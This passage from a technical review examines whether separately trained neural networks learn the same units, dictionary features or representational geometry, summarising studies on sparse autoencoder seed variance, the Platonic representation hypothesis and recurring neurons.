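*Agent Embeddings* (2018) says that image classifiers reliably learn edge detectors in shallow layers, while more semantic features sometimes differ. It then applies the 2015 method to small networks that balance a pole, an early attempt to test convergent learning outside image classification.

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) overstate the early findings in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. They write that an early matching method, which from their description must be that of Li and colleagues, found most representations in aligned networks to be equivalent. Combining the match rates for all five convolutional layers gives about 480 of 1,376 units (35%) with a partner above 0.5. Even those units are not necessarily equivalent, since 0.5 is a lenient threshold.

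Sharma and colleagues mainly examine the 2015 proposal to align units before averaging weights. They conclude that such alignment works for pairs of sufficiently wide networks, but that there is little evidence that each network's units can be put in a single order that aligns it with all the other networks at once.

### From units to dictionary features

If units mix features, researchers can look for universality among the features instead, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder calculates how active each feature in a large learned dictionary is, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct the original activations.

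In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared neurons and dictionary features between two language models with identical settings but different seeds. Each model had one transformer layer and 512 neurons, and the researchers trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on each. For every feature in one dictionary, they found the most correlated feature in the other, as in semi-matching. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way. These correlations correspond to explaining about 52% and 21% of the variance.

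Part of this difference may arise because each feature had eight times as many possible partners as each neuron. Some recurring features may also reflect the text more than what the models learned. When the researchers trained a dictionary on a model with randomly shuffled weights, they still found many features for single words, but they could make little sense of the other features.

They also checked whether correlated features have the same effect on the model's output. Each feature in such a model raises or lowers the score of every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Two features that responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, had activations with a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores were negatively correlated. This case is less like the fur and dog detectors than the negative correlation suggests, because both features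 strongly raised the score of the full stop that follows the abbreviation and differed mainly on tokens that were unlikely anyway. When the researchers considered only the effect on the token that actually came next, features with similar activations usually had similar effects.

This check goes further than the 2015 study, but it was possible because a one-layer model's features act almost directly on its output. In a deep image classifier, a middle-layer unit affects the output through many later units. The researchers also describe agreement between two models with the same architecture and data as the minimum universality one could hope for.

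Later studies of language models used sparse autoencoders to support other versions of the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces* (2024) matches features across models by correlation, then compares the geometric arrangement of the matched features in each model. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) describe universality as the hypothesis that different networks implement similar algorithms on similar tasks. They compared transformers with Mamba models, which have a different architecture.

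### When the dictionary depends on the seed

A dictionary feature that recurs in two models is good evidence of something shared, but a missing feature is harder to interpret, because the dictionary is also trained from a random seed. Paulo and Belrose measured how much this seed matters in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained several autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the autoencoders' starting weights.

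They matched the features of each pair of autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, using the cosine between features' weights instead of the correlation between their activations. They ran the matching once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, each time with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Two dictionaries of 32,768 features trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Letting several features match the same partner gave almost the same result, so requiring a different partner for each feature does not explain the low figures. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

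Many unmatched features were still easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature can therefore be meaningful to a person and still be missing from another dictionary of the same model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete and universal list of the features the model uses.

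Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, which Li and colleagues also used in their mappings, agreed more across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used an L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Agreement also fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training, so a single percentage cannot measure how universal a model's features are.

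If two dictionaries for one model share only 42% of their features, a similar figure for two separately trained models would not show that the models differ. Dictionaries may have replaced the problem of mixed units with a new source of variation between runs.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic explanation. They assume that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active for any text. Under certain conditions, they prove that a dictionary too small for all of these features will still recover the most common ones. An atomic feature is recoverable if

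$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature is active, *m* is the size of the dictionary, *C* is a constant, and the sum covers all features beyond the *m* most common. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks, so rarer features become recoverable.

They tested the theory on two models that convert text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The principal components of the same data, which are the directions of greatest variance, almost always matched less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

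Peng and colleagues varied the dictionary's size and training data, so their results do not directly contradict those of Paulo and Belrose. The two studies partly agree about which features recur. Paulo and Belrose found that all nine dictionaries shared the most frequently active features, while the rarest were not shared at all. But frequency does not fully explain which features recur, because many of their unmatched features were active more often than shared ones.

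### Shared geometry without shared units

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. The paper describes a representation by its kernel, a table of how similar the model's activations are for each pair of inputs. Two models are aligned if their tables are similar.

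This claim is about geometry rather than units. A rotation doesn't change a table based on distances or angles, so, as in Lu and colleagues' comparison, two models could have identical tables but no matching units.

Some later work blurs this distinction. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites Li and colleagues for the observation that networks with different starting weights often develop similar features, then describes the Platonic hypothesis as a formalisation of it. But Li and colleagues correlated individual units and did not compare the similarities between images, so either their results or the Platonic hypothesis could be correct without the other.

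Researchers also disagree about how much of the geometry converges. One common measure counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models, ignoring the exact distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Gröger et al., 2026) reports that after calibration against random permutations, larger models still agreed more on this measure, but this trend largely disappeared for several measures of geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that agreement weakens as the comparison of distances becomes stricter, but it finds that the relations that converge extend beyond each input's immediate neighbours.

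### Which units recur?

Other recent work has returned to single units to study what distinguishes those with counterparts in other models. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) predicted that units that cleanly track one feature would be more likely to recur. They tested this on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. For each unit, they calculated an automatic score of how selective and interpretable its responses are, and found its highest absolute correlation with any unit in another model.

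More selective units had closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons, counting each pair of models in both directions. The relationship was weaker in three language models. In recordings of neurons from two macaques, the correlations were small and not statistically significant.

The vision models differed in architecture, so this is more direct evidence about universality than a comparison of seeds would be. But Zhou and Klindt took the units from late layers, where some of the agreement may come from shared image categories. The results do not explain the low match rates that Li and colleagues found in the middle layers.

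Zhou and Klindt also offer a theoretical reason why clean units might recur. They consider networks with as many units as features, where the features are never negative. Among the networks that classify optimally and have a fixed activation variance, they look for the one with the smallest average squared activations. They prove that if activations cannot be negative, each unit in this network must carry exactly one feature. Two such networks would then match unit for unit, apart from order and scale.

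An example with two features shows how mixing can raise the total average squared activation. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary independently, each with an exponential distribution of mean 1 and variance 1. If two units carry one feature each, the total is 4. If they instead carry $0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$ and $0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2$, each still has a variance of 1, but the total rises to 5.92. Changing the first unit to $0.8z_1 - 0.6z_2$ brings the total back down to 4, but that unit would sometimes need to be negative, which a ReLU does not allow.

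Even under these favourable conditions, training does not always reach the clean solution. In simulations with five known features and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), only three of ten seeds came close to it within a million training steps. All ten did when weight decay was strong enough. The theorem also does not apply to networks with more features than units, which probably includes real networks.

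Dravid and colleagues examined how the number of recurring units changes with model size. They counted two neurons as recurring if each was the other's most correlated neuron. In the earlier example with units A, B, C and a, b, c, this rule keeps the same two pairs as partial soft matching.

For vision, they compared image generators with models trained to recognise or represent images, at sizes from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The number of recurring neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons *N*,

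$$R = cN^{\alpha},$$

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. Language models gave similar exponents. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to about 40% of its previous value. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend.

These results support the claim that some units recur, even between models with different architectures and training objectives, but they give little support to the idea that most units will recur once models are large enough. Duplicates may explain part of the fall in the share of matched units, since a group of near-copies in one model may have only a few mutual best partners in another. The share could also fall even as whole layers become more similar, and both Morcos and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues found greater similarity between layers in wider networks.

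*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models that differed only in their seed, and also found that only a minority of neurons recurred. Between 1% and 5% consistently activated on the same inputs across the models, and these usually had clear interpretations. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds that such neurons appear early in training and that removing them significantly worsens the model's predictions.

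Dravid and colleagues warn against treating recurring neurons as a complete account of what models share. They say models may also share circuits or subspaces that have no matching neurons, and they cite Wang and colleagues' 2018 study for the point about subspaces.
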